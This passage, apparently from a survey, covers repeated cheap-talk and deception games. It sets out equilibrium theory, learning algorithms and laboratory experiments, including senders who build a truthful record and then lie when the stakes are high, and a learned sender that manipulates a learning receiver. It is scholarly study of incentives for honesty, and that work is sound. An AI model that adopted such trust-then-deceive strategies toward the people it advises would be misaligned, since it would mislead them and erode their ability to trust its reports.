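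If the receiver took exact figures at face value, an adviser with a bias of 1/20 would add 0.05 to every one, so he cannot credibly reveal the exact state. But he can credibly say which of a few intervals it lies in. With this bias there can be at most three intervals, with lengths of 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533. The receiver responds to each report by choosing the interval's midpoint, which gives budgets of about 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733.

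The adviser has no reason to lie because these budgets are far enough apart. Suppose the state is 0.133, on the border between the first two intervals. He would like a budget of 0.183, which is as far from 0.067 as from 0.3, so he gains nothing by naming the higher interval. In any lower state, the lower budget is closer to what he wants. Wolitzky derives the general rule that each interval must be 4*b* longer than the one before. Here that means 0.2 longer, so three intervals fit if the first has length 0.133, but four would need a total length of more than 1.2.

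The number of credible messages falls quickly as the bias grows. A bias of 0.1 allows two intervals, and a bias of 0.25 or more leaves only babbling. Garrido-Merchán points out that a bigger vocabulary doesn't change this, because the limit comes from the two sides' conflicting interests. Crawford and Sobel show more generally that the best equilibrium becomes more informative for the receiver as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Kono and Kandori (2021) later found mistakes in the proof that equilibria of this form exist, but supplied a correct one.

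Three intervals are still useful because they reduce the receiver's average squared error from 0.083 with no advice to 0.016. The adviser would prefer to be more precise, since his average loss would fall from 0.018 to 0.0025 if he could report exact figures and be believed.

Repetition makes exact reports easy to sustain here. The adviser gains at most 0.0025, once, by adding 0.05 to a figure. If the receiver finds out and ignores him for ever, he loses 0.083 in every later round. By the same calculation as in the investment game, he does at least as well by staying honest if δ is at least about 0.03. Even if she notices only one exaggeration in twenty, a δ of 0.375 is enough. The δ needed to keep an adviser honest therefore depends heavily on how far his interests differ from the receiver's, and it is very low when they mostly agree.

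### What the folk theorem adds

The thresholds so far come from particular strategies. The folk theorem is a more general result about which outcomes repetition can support. Roughly, some equilibrium of the repeated game yields any given pair of average payoffs if the players could jointly produce it, it gives each player more than the other could hold them down to, and both players are patient enough.

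Economists have proved versions of it for cheap talk. Meng proved one in 2021 for a setting much like the advice game, with a new and unrelated state in each round. In *Dynamic communication with biased senders*, Margaria and Smolin studied senders who, like the adviser here, want the same thing in every state, but they let each state affect the odds of the next. They found equilibria in which the receiver makes perfectly informed decisions in almost every round, even where a single round would convey no information.

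The theorem also covers the case in which a bad investment costs only 0.5. Ignoring the adviser doesn't hurt him in that case, so the receiver needs the harsher threat of not investing at all. At δ = 0.9, refusing to invest for three rounds after a lie is enough to deter him. Refusing costs her 0.25 a round, so she needs a reason to do it. He can give her one by withholding useful advice until she has refused for three rounds in a row. Refusing for all three rounds is then worth 3.65 to her, compared with 3.53 for giving in at the start. A mayor in office for one term would never refuse, because a later mayor would get the benefit.

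Yet the theorem shows only that honesty is possible, not that it is likely. In the basic game, it allows almost any pair of payoffs inside the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.75, 0), where the adviser's payoff is listed first. Ignoring every message also remains an equilibrium, however patient the players are. Garrido-Merchán makes the same point about the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where knowing that two agents reached an equilibrium tells us almost nothing about how they behave. Jaques and colleagues' remark that a liar would lose influence describes one equilibrium among many.

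### What if the two sides can make up?

Suppose the adviser has lied and the receiver is ignoring him. Both now earn 0 in every round, but they could each earn 0.5 by agreeing to forget the lie, so that he tells the truth and she trusts him again. If the adviser expects this, the threat of being ignored no longer deters him from lying. Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, compare the receiver to a parent who warns a child that nobody believes a liar but doesn't want to carry out the threat. Shortening the punishment to three rounds doesn't help, because both would still prefer to skip it.

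Kivinen and Kuzmics therefore require that the players never reach a point where both would prefer to switch to another part of the same plan. They prove that the receiver then can't even come close to the full benefit of honest advice if the two sides disagree in some states and each state has its own single best action for her.

The reason is that a punishment now has to leave the receiver at least as well off as usual, or she would agree to drop it. If she usually earns 0.5, the most she can get, the punishment must also give her 0.5. She can earn that only by believing honest advice, but an adviser she believes can earn 1 in every round by lying. To have a punishment that hurts the adviser and not herself, she must accept less than 0.5 in normal times.

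In the advice game, the investor could invest in a quarter of the rounds in which the adviser honestly reports a bad state. This lowers her average to 0.25 a round and raises his to 0.625. If he lies, she stops investing after "bad" reports and invests after only 60% of "good" ones. As long as he is truthful during this punishment, she earns 0.3 a round, more than the 0.25 she earned before, so she has no reason to end it early. He can earn at most 0.6 a round whatever he reports, less than the 0.625 he earned before he lied.

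Under Kivinen and Kuzmics' conditions, the receiver's average payoff in this game must always be below 0.3, so she gives up at least two-fifths of the value of honest advice. In their own example, a salesperson knows whether a product is good, and two-thirds of products are bad. The customer earns 1 for each correct decision, so she averages 2/3 without advice and 1 with perfect advice. If the two can renegotiate, the efficient arrangements give her less than 5/6, so she gives up at least half of what perfect advice would add.

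The receiver can make this concession by sometimes acting against her own interest while the adviser tells the truth, or by following his advice even though she knows he lies in some of the bad states. Both produce the same investments, so in a long and stable relationship she may accept some lying in exchange for advice.

This argument may not apply widely. Kivinen and Kuzmics assume that each side can see the other's full strategy after every round, including any probabilities, though they argue that seeing the states, messages and actions would be enough. They also give an example in which full honesty survives because the receiver can punish the adviser with a second action that is just as good for her and much worse for him. Replacing a liar with an equally good adviser would presumably work the same way, and so would a fixed rule that isn't open to negotiation. The argument is strongest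 when the receiver has only one source of advice and can't do without it.

### Programs that learn the game

The calculations so far assume that players work out their best strategies. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, instead had two simple learning programs play the budget game. The state took one of six evenly spaced values, the sender had six messages, and the receiver had eleven possible actions. The sender stored an estimate of what each message would earn in each state, and the receiver stored an estimate of what each action would earn after each message. Both usually chose the option with the highest estimate but sometimes tried others, less often as time went on. After each round, each program moved the estimate for the option it had chosen towards the reward it received.

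Condorelli and Furlan ran this 1,000 times at each level of bias, for up to ten million rounds per run. The programs nearly always settled into an equilibrium of the one-shot game. Their messages were informative unless babbling was the only equilibrium, and they became less informative as the bias grew. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the programs reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative one. At smaller biases they often did worse than theory allows, and they communicated perfectly only when the bias was close to zero.

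In one variation, where low states were more common than high ones, the receiver earned less than it would have by ignoring the messages, while the sender earned more than it would have by babbling. The sender had apparently learned to manipulate a receiver that was still learning from its own rewards. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for this, but suspect it has to do with the receiver sometimes having several equally good actions to choose from.

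In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) also trained a sender on its rewards, but they paired it with a receiver that always knew the sender's current policy and responded in the best way. They prove that no outcome is stable when the sender has a bias. In their simulations, the sender used a single message for all the high states. For low states, it kept exaggerating by switching to the message that had previously meant the next state up. The receiver immediately reinterpreted each message, so the sender gained little from exaggerating and the messages stayed informative. Both sides earned more than in the best one-shot equilibrium. But the receiver had to keep up with every change in the sender's policy, which would be hard for most listeners.

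Neither pair of programs played the kind of repeated game that makes honesty worthwhile in the investment game. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver chose its action from the current message alone, so it couldn't respond differently to a sender that had just lied. The sender's training counted only the current round's reward. Each of the ten million training rounds was therefore a one-shot game. Condorelli and Furlan chose this design to represent a large population whose members meet anonymously. In the investment game, a similar pair would most likely learn to babble.

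Garrido-Merchán states that, in general, policies that ignore the past can sustain only the equilibria of a single round, however long training lasts. A very small memory can be enough to change this. To carry out the grim trigger, the receiver needs to remember only whether this adviser has ever lied to her. The adviser's training must also count the rewards of later rounds, with a discount factor of at least 2/3.

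## People who advise the same partner or a series of strangers

People who play advice games have the memory that Condorelli and Furlan's programs lacked, and many also dislike lying. Measuring what repetition adds to their honesty requires first knowing how honest they are with someone they will never deal with again.

### Lying to somebody once

In *Deception*, Gneezy (2005) paired each sender with an anonymous receiver for a single exchange. The sender saw how much two options, A and B, would pay each of them. The sender then told the receiver either that A would earn her more or that B would, and she picked an option. A always paid the receiver more, while B paid the sender more, so a sender who said B would earn her more was lying. The receiver never learned the amounts, so she could not discover or punish a lie.

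Gneezy varied how much the lie would earn the sender and how much it would cost the receiver. He also had other participants choose between the same options without any messages, to see how many would take the extra money openly.

| Sender gains from B | Receiver loses from B | Senders who lied | People who chose B directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | 36% | 66% |
| $1 | $10 | 17% | 42% |
| $10 | $10 | 52% | 90% |

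Senders lied less when the lie hurt the receiver more, even for the same gain, and they lied more when they had more to gain. Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in *Deception*, argue that guilt can explain this pattern but a fixed cost of lying can't. Hurkens and Kartik read the same results differently. For every 100 people who would take the money openly, about 55, 40 and 58 were willing to lie for it in the three conditions, and these differences are small enough to be due to chance. The results would then fit a population with two kinds of people: those who never lie and those who lie whenever they prefer the outcome. On this reading, the receiver's loss matters because people care about her money, and they care just as much when no lie is involved.

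Many senders gave up money to tell the truth to a stranger. *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) pooled 90 experiments. Most of them asked people to report something only they could see, such as the roll of a die, and paid them according to the report. People lied surprisingly little. The best-fitting explanation was that people want both to be honest and to look honest.

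In cheap talk experiments, senders usually reveal more than they would in the most informative equilibrium, which economists call overcommunication. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports that this pattern persists when participants can write freely instead of choosing from a short list of messages.

### A cost of lying

Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds this reluctance to Crawford and Sobel's theory. A sender who knows the state is *t* but claims it is *t′* bears a cost of *k* × *C*(*t′*, *t*), where *k* measures how much this cost matters to him. In the simplest case, *C* is lowest when he tells the truth, and each further step away from the truth adds more to the cost than the last. If *k* is zero, lying has no cost and the model is again one of cheap talk.

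In this model, a sender who wants a bigger budget still nearly always exaggerates. The receiver expects this and discounts every claim, so an honest sender would do badly. In low states, the sender makes a different exaggerated claim for each state, so the receiver can work out the exact state. In high states, senders run out of higher claims to make and share the top few messages. The larger *k* is, the less senders exaggerate and the more the receiver learns. De Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) tested several theories against an experiment in which senders could talk, burn money to look credible, or do both, and found that Kartik's model fitted best.

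Kartik intends the cost of lying to include more than a guilty conscience. It also includes the effort of falsifying accounts and the risk of a fine after an audit, and he gives the example of stock analysts who have a reputation for accuracy to protect. A reputation in a repeated game is therefore another source of this cost. A program trained only on reward has no conscience to make lying costly unless its training supplies something equivalent.

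In the investment game of the last section, honest advisers can make trust worthwhile even in a single round. Suppose a share *h* of advisers never lie and the rest always say "good". The chance that "good" is true is then 1/(2 − *h*), which reaches the receiver's break-even point of two-thirds when *h* is one half. If at least half the advisers are honest, she should invest when she hears "good", and the liars profit from the others' honesty.

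### Three ways to respond to advice

Wilson and Vespa (2020), in *Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, tested whether a continuing relationship makes people more honest. Their game resembles the investment game but adds partial investment as a cautious middle option. The state is good or bad with equal probability. The sender sees the state and says "invest" or "don't invest", and the receiver then invests fully, partially or not at all.

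| State | Full investment | Partial investment | No investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | sender $3, receiver $3 | sender $1, receiver $2 | both $0 |
| Bad | sender $3, receiver $0 | sender $1, receiver $2 | sender $0, receiver $3 |

The instructions reprinted in Wilson and Vespa (2019), *Online Appendix to Information Transmission under the Shadow of the Future*, use neutral labels. A "recommender" tells a "decision-maker" to go left or right, and the middle option is called "middle". Participants kept the same role for all 20 games in a session. After each round, the computer rolled a 100-sided die, and the game continued if the number was 75 or less, which gives a δ of 3/4 and an average of four rounds per game.

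Partners stayed together for all the rounds of a game and met somebody new for the next game, while strangers met somebody new every round. In most games, receivers learned the true state at the end of each round, so they knew whether the sender had lied. In the last five games, they learned it only after making their next decision. They could still respond to a lie, because they made that decision separately for each state the previous round might have had.

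In a single round, a receiver who learns nothing from the message does best by investing partially. She then gets a guaranteed $2, compared with an average of $1.50 from either alternative, and the sender gets $1. If he were honest and she acted on his message, she would invest fully in good states, and they would earn a total of $6 instead of $3. In bad states the total is $3 whatever she does. Honesty therefore adds an average of $1.50 a round, and how they split it depends on how she responds to bad news.

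### Why the threat to ignore a liar may fail

In the most obvious arrangement, the sender advises honestly and the receiver follows the advice exactly, investing fully in good states and not at all in bad ones. Wilson and Vespa call this full extraction, because the receiver takes the full value of the information. She averages $3 a round and the sender averages $1.50.

Suppose the receiver threatens to ignore the sender for ever if he lies, and to invest partially in every round from then on. In a bad state, the truth earns him nothing and a believed lie earns him $3. Once she ignores him, he earns $1 a round instead of an average of $1.50. He can expect three more rounds, so he lies, gaining $3 now and losing $1.50 later. The threat would deter him only if δ were at least 6/7. When δ is 3/4, she needs a harsher threat that holds him to $0.50 a round or less, which would often require her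 to refuse to invest at all. Refusing in every round would cost her $0.50 a round compared with investing partially.

For some senders, no δ is high enough to make honesty worthwhile. Wilson and Vespa prove this for a version of the budget game in which the state can be any number from 0 to 1, the receiver wants the budget to match the state, and the sender wants the highest possible budget in every state. The sender's payoff is concave, so each addition to the budget is worth no more to him than the one before.

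If a sender's payoff is the square root of the budget and all states are equally likely, honesty gives him a budget that varies between 0 and 1 and an average payoff of 0.667. If the receiver ignores him, she sets a budget of 0.5 every time, and he gets 0.707. He does better when ignored because he dislikes the variation that honest reports cause. Exaggerating therefore gets him a bigger budget now and a steadier one afterwards, once she ignores him. If extra budget were always worth the same to him, he would get the same average payoff from being ignored as from being honest, and he would still gain by exaggerating today.

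The general proof uses the same two steps. First, the receiver's budget when she ignores the sender is, by assumption, at least as high as the average state. Second, a sender with a concave payoff likes a fixed budget at least as much as a varying one with the same average. Being ignored therefore never leaves him worse off, so there is no loss for δ to weight.

The proof, though, assumes that the adviser wants more in every state and that the listener will give him a comfortable amount even without advice. In the two-action investment game, by contrast, the adviser earned nothing when the receiver ignored him, because she stopped investing. The biased adviser in the original budget game wanted the budget to rise and fall with the state, so a fixed budget hurt him. Other threats might still work against an adviser who fits the proof's assumptions.

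### The information rent

In Wilson and Vespa's game, the receiver can get honest advice by paying the sender for bad news. She invests fully when he says "invest" and partially when he says "don't invest", although she knows that not investing would earn her more in that case. Wilson and Vespa call the $1 he gets from the partial investment an information rent, a payment that gives him an incentive to reveal what he knows.

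Suppose the state is good in the first round. The adviser says so, the investor invests fully, and each earns $3. In the second round, the state is bad. The adviser says "don't invest" and the investor invests partially, so the adviser earns $1 and the investor earns $2. If they continue like this, the adviser averages $2 a round and the investor averages $2.50. Both earn more than they would if the investor ignored the advice.

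When the third state is also bad, he could say "invest" and earn $3 instead of $1. She would discover the lie when the round ended and invest partially from then on. He would gain $2 but lose an average of $1 in each of the three rounds he can still expect. He would be $1 worse off, so he tells the truth.

Once he has honestly said "don't invest", she could also be tempted to keep the rent by not investing, which would earn her $3 instead of $2. But he would then stop being honest and say "invest" every time, and her average would fall from $2.50 to $2. She would gain $1 but lose $1.50 over the three further rounds she could expect. Each side sticks to the arrangement as long as δ is at least 2/3. In the experiment δ was 3/4, so honest revelation was an equilibrium for partners.

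Under full extraction, the receiver gets $1.00 of the extra $1.50 a round that honesty produces, and the sender gets $0.50. The rent reverses these shares. It resembles the concession the receiver makes in Kivinen and Kuzmics so that she can still punish a liar when the two sides can renegotiate, but here it is needed even if they never renegotiate.

Strangers have no such equilibrium. In principle, a chain reaction could deter lying: a receiver who has met a liar stops trusting everyone, the senders she disappoints stop being honest, and the distrust spreads until it reaches the liar. But Wilson and Vespa show that it would spread too slowly to support full honesty and efficient investment. In a session of 14 people, a liar's next receiver can't yet have been affected by the lie. In the round after that, only one of the six receivers he might meet would have stopped trusting senders.

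### Partners who lied almost as much as strangers

In the last eight games, partners who saw a bad state reported it truthfully only 26% of the time. Wilson and Vespa estimate a rate of about 17% for strangers, and the difference is small enough to be chance. In the first round of a game, partners were honest 40% of the time and strangers about 19%, but that difference is only weakly significant. Partners also didn't become more honest with experience, since they had reported bad states truthfully about 38% of the time in their first twelve games.

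When partners said "invest", it was true 57% of the time, well short of the two-thirds that would make full investment worthwhile. Receivers sensibly invested only partially after most of these messages, and chose full investment after just a quarter of them. As a result, full investment occurred in only 28% of good states, and partners missed most of the gain from honesty. Babbling was the most common behaviour, although theory allows much better outcomes in this setting. Wilson and Vespa contrast this with the overcommunication that other researchers find in one-shot games, where theory allows less communication.

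Among partners, senders were markedly less likely to lie in the next bad state if the receiver had responded generously to their previous advice, investing fully after "invest" or partially after "don't invest". Senders paired with strangers showed no such response. Receivers were also more willing to follow "invest" if the sender had told the truth in the previous round, and this effect was stronger among partners.

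Wilson and Vespa then estimated which strategies best fitted people's choices in the last eight games. About 57% of the senders' behaviour fitted a strategy of always saying "invest", while about 24% fitted being honest for as long as the receiver paid the rent. Only about 8% of the receivers' behaviour fitted paying it. Another 14% fitted full extraction, in which receivers trusted honest senders but gave them nothing for bad news. Senders who were honest only if paid therefore seldom met receivers who would pay, and they soon gave up.

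The receivers' reluctance may have been reasonable. Among partners who heard "don't invest" in the first round, those who then invested nothing averaged $2.33 a round over the game, compared with $1.77 for those who invested partially. The comparison is rough, because few receivers invested partially and they weren't assigned to do so at random, but it suggests that receivers who paid the rent by investing partially could not count on honesty in return.

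Reputations may also form too slowly in such short games. Honest and dishonest senders both say "invest" when the state is good, so a receiver may wait several rounds for any evidence of which kind he faces. Wilson and Vespa tested this by having senders choose their message for each state before the computer drew one. The receiver saw both choices after the round, so an honest sender could prove his honesty at once, even if the state was good. Senders in this version chose the truth about bad states 32% of the time, six percentage points more than ordinary partners, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Even with better monitoring, senders and receivers still disagreed about what honesty was worth.

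### Letting the pairs talk or pay

If partners fail because they can't agree on how to share the gains, talking beforehand should help. In another set of sessions, participants played twelve games under the ordinary rules and behaved much like other partners. From the thirteenth game on, each pair could chat before the first round. Senders then told the truth about bad states 80% of the time, receivers invested fully after 83% of "invest" messages, and pairs reached full investment in 86% of good states.

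Two coders read the chats. Where their classifications agreed, 77% of the conversations mentioned the information rent and only 7% mentioned full extraction. Typically, one side proposed that the sender would be honest if the receiver chose the middle option after bad news, and the other agreed. Some pairs varied this, for example by taking turns getting the $3 in bad states. One sender in a five-round game promised, "ill only swindle you once", and his partner agreed that this was fair.

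Only about 7% of the conversations that discussed the rent clearly mentioned a punishment for breaking the agreement. One receiver did tell partner after partner that after the first false recommendation she would always choose the middle option. Others may have taken such a punishment for granted. They may also have kept to their agreements because they had given their word, and Wilson and Vespa's design can't separate that motive from agreement on a plan. Pairs that mentioned the rent were about 50 percentage points more likely to invest fully in every good state, which supports Wilson and Vespa's explanation, but more cooperative people may also have been more likely to mention it.

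In another version, without any promises, the receiver could pay the sender explicitly rather than disguising the rent as a partial investment. Senders told the truth about bad states 57% of the time, more than twice the rate among ordinary partners. After "don't invest", receivers usually invested nothing, and many paid the sender instead. But the share of receivers' behaviour that fitted paying the rent fell from about 57% in the first twelve games to about 35% in the last eight.

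Wilson and Vespa also ran two versions with different payoffs, in which the single-round equilibrium was already the worst outcome that either side could force on the other. A receiver could therefore impose no harsher punishment than ignoring the sender. Without chat or payments, partners told the truth about bad states 61% of the time in one version and 52% in the other. Full extraction was now the most common pattern among receivers, who no longer needed to reward senders for honesty. Neither version was run with strangers for comparison, so part of the improvement may have come from the payoffs alone. Every version of the game had only three sessions, so there were few independent groups.

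### Losing influence without becoming honest

Jaques and colleagues expected honesty because they thought a liar would lose influence over time. Wilson and Vespa's senders did lose influence, since receivers mostly fell back on partial investment, but most senders kept lying. Once nobody believed them, they had nothing to gain from honesty, and a sender who reported a bad state might even lose the $1 that a wary receiver would have given him.

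Among strangers, senders who lied about a bad state in the first round averaged $1.39 a round over the game, and those who told the truth averaged $0.80. Among partners, the averages were $1.29 and $1.24. Honest senders with partners earned much less than the liars in the first round but made up nearly all of the difference later. Senders chose for themselves whether to lie, so these figures aren't a clean measure of what lying earned. They do suggest that repetition removed almost all of the gain from lying without making honesty clearly more profitable.

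The result is strong evidence against the claim that repetition by itself prevents lying, at least when δ is 3/4 and the sender wants the same action in every state. It is weaker evidence about more patient senders. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Jaques and colleagues used, the threat to ignore a liar would have been enough to support full extraction in this game, with no rent. But partners would still have had to find that equilibrium, and the payoffs that made babbling acceptable would have been the same.

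The receiver has to pay an information rent only because Wilson and Vespa's sender, like the café's adviser, wants one particular action. If the sender were paid for having his advice followed, roughly as the message policy in Cleanup was rewarded, his fee would already include that rent.

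## Senders who tell the truth until the stakes are high

Wilson and Vespa's senders had the same few dollars at stake in every round, so they had no reason to save a lie for later. But in many relationships, one decision matters far more than the others. As in the advice game, a high enough stake in one round can make even an honest adviser lie. A sender who expects such a round can also prepare for it by telling the truth until then.

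### An enemy who behaves like a friend

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a receiver who does not know whether her adviser is a friend, who wants what she wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. She can judge him only by his record, so he becomes credible by consistently giving her accurate and valuable information. Sobel uses this to explain how long-term arrangements can work without binding contracts. But an enemy can build the same record, and Sobel also describes when he benefits from using her trust to deceive her.

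*An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2016) gives the example of a waiter called Vincent, from a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. At a large table, Vincent would tell the first customer that the starter she had picked wasn't at its best that evening, and suggest a cheaper one. The table then trusted him when he recommended the most expensive wine.

They turned Sobel's idea into a game of 20 rounds, in which the fifth round counts five times as much as any other. In each round the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The sender sees it and reports 0 or 1, and the receiver chooses any number between 0 and 1. She then learns the state, and so whether he lied. In an ordinary round she earns 100 points minus 100 times the square of her error, and an enemy sender earns the points she loses. Her best choice therefore differs from the message by the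 probability she assigns to a lie. If she hears "1" and thinks there is a 30% chance of a lie, she should choose 0.7.

One sender in five is a friend who always tells the truth, and the rest are enemies. Suppose the game has only one round, worth five times the usual amount. If enemies always lied, 80% of messages would be false, and the receiver would lean towards the opposite of each message. Enemies would then do better by telling the truth. In equilibrium they lie five times in eight, which makes half of all messages false, so the receiver chooses 0.5 whatever she hears and an enemy earns 125 points.

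An enemy can do better when four ordinary rounds come first. A single lie proves that he isn't a friend, so a receiver who has heard only the truth grows more trusting. In equilibrium, about 14% of enemies tell the truth for four rounds and lie in the fifth. A rational receiver expects some of them to do this, so she moves about 0.35 away from the message in the fifth round, compared with only about 0.08 in the fourth. The enemy's lie still does more damage than if they had met only for that round, and it earns him about 210 points instead of 125.

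He earned about 70 fewer points by sending four true messages than he would have if the receiver had ignored him, because an enemy earns very little when the receiver believes the truth. Losing his influence after the lie is therefore no punishment. He gets 25 points in each ordinary round when he is ignored, more than he would get by staying honest and trusted. Jaques and colleagues' argument that a liar loses influence assumes that influence is worth keeping, but an enemy values it only because the receiver has to trust him for the lie to work.

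### Deception in the laboratory

Ettinger and Jehiel ran this game with students in Paris, adding sessions until 2019 for a total of 417 participants. In the standard version, eight people and two truthful machines sent messages to ten receivers. Participants played the 20-round game five times, with partners reassigned at random each time. Receivers knew that one sender in five was a machine and that human senders lied half the time on average, but not that human senders earned money by misleading them. To keep the average at half, the software gave each human sender 9, 10 or 11 false messages to use whenever they liked.

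About 28% of the human senders told the truth for four rounds and lied in the fifth, twice the share that would do so in equilibrium. They averaged 361 points over those five rounds, while senders who lied earlier averaged 292. In equilibrium both groups would have earned the same, because otherwise senders would switch to the better strategy.

Deceivers profited because receivers trusted them too much in the fifth round. Receivers who had not yet caught a lie moved about 0.33 away from the message in the first round and a little over 0.28 in the fifth, almost the same as in the fourth. By the fifth round, 28% of the human senders were deceivers with a clean record. Humans made up 80% of senders, so these deceivers were about 22% of the total, compared with 20% for the machines. A receiver who saw a clean record was therefore slightly more likely to be facing a deceiver than a machine, and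 should have moved a little more than halfway.

Among receivers who had heard four true messages, 57% followed the sender more and more closely through the fifth round, while another 24% did so for four rounds and then drew back. Those who drew back could expect 695 points over the five rounds, compared with 615 for those who kept trusting the sender. A receiver who ignored every message and always chose 0.5 would have earned 675, 60 more than the trusting group could expect.

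### Taking an average for a rule

Ettinger and Jehiel explain the trusting majority by what they call coarse reasoning. A coarse receiver knows that people lie half the time and assumes that they do so in every round, whatever the stakes. She therefore takes each true message as evidence that the sender is a machine, since a human would have lied half the time. She puts the chance of a lie at 40% in the first round, then at 33%, 25% and 17%, and at only 10% in the fifth, when she is 80% sure that the sender is a machine. Her arithmetic is correct, but she overlooks the possibility that a human would wait to lie until the stakes are high.

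An enemy who faces such a receiver earns 36 points from four true messages and 405 from the lie, or 441 in total. If he lies in the first round instead, he earns 236 over the five rounds.

In Ettinger and Jehiel's full model, a quarter of senders and a quarter of receivers reason well and the rest reason coarsely. Coarse senders lie at random because they don't see how a message affects later trust. Ettinger and Jehiel chose the share of one quarter to match the senders' behaviour, so the fit to that behaviour is little evidence for the model. It is stronger evidence that the same share roughly matches the 24% of receivers who drew back, and that the model correctly predicts which strategy earns more.

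In four of the sessions, receivers also estimated how likely it was that they were facing a machine. The trusting group learned no more from a true message in the fifth round than from one in the fourth. The cautious group's estimate dipped slightly before the fifth message and jumped if that message turned out to be true. This suggests that the cautious receivers expected a lie in the fifth round and weren't simply nervous about a larger bet.

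### What changes when the game changes

Ettinger and Jehiel varied the game in several ways. In the table, a deceiver is a human sender who told the truth in the first four rounds and lied in the fifth. The points are averages over the first five rounds.

| Version | Deceivers | Deceivers in equilibrium | Points for deceivers | Points for earlier liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28% | 14% | 361 | 292 |
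| One sender in ten is a machine | 25% | 7.5% | 355 | 297 |
| Fifth round counts ten times | 19% | 18% | 675 | 403 |
| Receivers know the senders' motives | 19% | 14% | 317 | 290 |
| Game ends after the fifth round | 5% | 14% | 353 | 316 |

Reducing the number of truthful machines barely affected how often senders deceived, though it should have made deception much rarer because a clean record is then weaker evidence that a sender is a truthful machine. When the fifth round counted ten times as much as the others, deceivers were about as common as in equilibrium, yet they still earned far more than senders who lied earlier. In another version, where senders could lie as often as they liked, they lied 46% of the time and 28% of them deceived, so the fixed number of lies doesn't explain the results. Gneezy's senders had often given up money to be honest with a stranger, but few senders here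 were always honest. Ettinger and Jehiel attribute this to the direct opposition of interests.

Receivers who knew the senders' motives learned quickly. In the first two games, deceivers earned 375 and 386 points, compared with 298 and 257 for senders who lied earlier, but in the last three games deceivers had no clear advantage. In the standard version, receivers became more cautious mainly if someone had deceived them. In the last two games, 30% of those who had been deceived became more cautious in the fifth round, compared with 3% of the others. People can learn to resist this tactic over several relationships, although each person may have to lose an important round first. Ettinger and Jehiel also point out that inexperienced people keep replacing experienced ones.

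Neither theory explains the last row of the table. Equilibrium predicts the same behavior in the first five rounds whether or not 15 more follow, and coarse reasoning predicts almost no difference. But when the game ended after round five, senders rarely told the truth until the high-stakes round and then lied. They seemed to lie at random instead, and Ettinger and Jehiel admit that they have no good explanation. Their result is solid when the stakes peak in the middle of a relationship, but it may not hold when they peak at the end.

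### Lies that pass for errors

All these receivers could be certain that a sender who sent one false message was an enemy. Real advisers also make honest mistakes, and Benabou and Laroque's *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (1992) extends Sobel's model to allow for them. Its senders, such as company insiders or financial gurus, have private information about an asset and can profit from misleading announcements. Because their information is imperfect, the public can't tell a lie from a mistake, so an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

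Suppose an adviser's information is right 90% of the time, so an honest adviser's messages are false 10% of the time. An opportunist who reverses a third of his messages sends false ones about 37% of the time. If a receiver thinks the two types are equally likely and then hears one false message, her estimate of the chance that the adviser is honest falls from 50% to about 21%. In Sobel's setting, it would have fallen to zero permanently. Here, an opportunist can bring her estimate back above 50% with four true messages in a row and then lie again.

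If the opportunist kept lying at this rate, the public would eventually tell the two types apart, but he can lie less when his reputation is low. Morris (1997) describes him as sometimes investing in his reputation and sometimes exploiting it. Benabou and Laroque conclude that regulators may need to restrict insiders' trading where truthfulness is hard to verify. Such restrictions remove the profit from lying instead of relying on the public to detect the lie.

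A sender's lies can also be hard to punish because people expect some dishonesty from him. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) studies a sender who, like the adviser in the investment game, wants the same action in every state. One example is a health agency that wants the public to take precautions whether the risk of infection is high or low. The public can't rule out that the agency is a type that always reports high risk truthfully and raises false alarms at a fixed rate.

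Suppose the risk is high in a third of periods, and this type raises a false alarm in 40% of the others. The public follows a warning if it is more likely than not to be true, so it tolerates false alarms in up to half of low-risk periods. Suppose also that the public is 95% sure it is dealing with this type, but the agency is in fact an opportunist that warns every time. The public expects false alarms in about 43% of low-risk periods, so it believes the warning. When the warning turns out to be false, the public's confidence that it is dealing with this type falls only to about 88%, because this type raises false alarms too. A second false alarm lowers it to about 75%, which is too low for the agency to warn every time and still be believed.

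Mathevet and colleagues find this behaviour in the equilibrium that is best for the sender, when his reputation is very high. He then lies whenever he has something to gain, and the receiver follows him anyway. When his reputation is lower, he mixes truth and lies, and with rare exceptions he lies more often the better his reputation is.

A very patient sender can earn almost as much this way as he could by binding himself to the most profitable rate of lying. Best and Quigley showed that repetition alone doesn't allow this. It becomes possible when receivers think the sender may be partly honest by nature, because he can then profit for a long time by imitating that type. But Mathevet and colleagues add that, for any given level of patience, imitating a type that lies almost as much as receivers will tolerate gives him a low payoff unless his reputation is already extremely high.

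### Starting small

If senders save their lies for important decisions, a receiver might start with unimportant decisions and raise the stakes over time. In *Starting small to communicate*, Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) show when this is the best arrangement. In their model the receiver has the hidden motive, not the sender, so the result applies to lying senders only by analogy.

In one of their examples, a manufacturer recommends prices to a retailer who knows less about demand than he does. The right price in each period is either 0 or 1. The manufacturer and an unbiased retailer both want to charge that price, but a biased retailer prefers a price higher by *b*. Each party's loss is the square of the gap between the price charged and the price they prefer, multiplied by that period's stake. The manufacturer sees what the retailer charges, and once a biased retailer has charged her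 own preferred price, he stops telling her anything useful.

A biased retailer who pretends to be unbiased for one more period loses *b*² times the current stake, because she charges a price she dislikes. But she avoids losing a quarter of the next stake, because without information her price would be off by 1/2. She is indifferent if each stake is 4*b*² times the one before. With *b* = 1, the stakes over five periods are 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, so the last period accounts for three-quarters of the total value. With a larger conflict of interest, the stakes must start smaller and grow faster. At *b* = 1.5, each stake would have to be nine times the one before.

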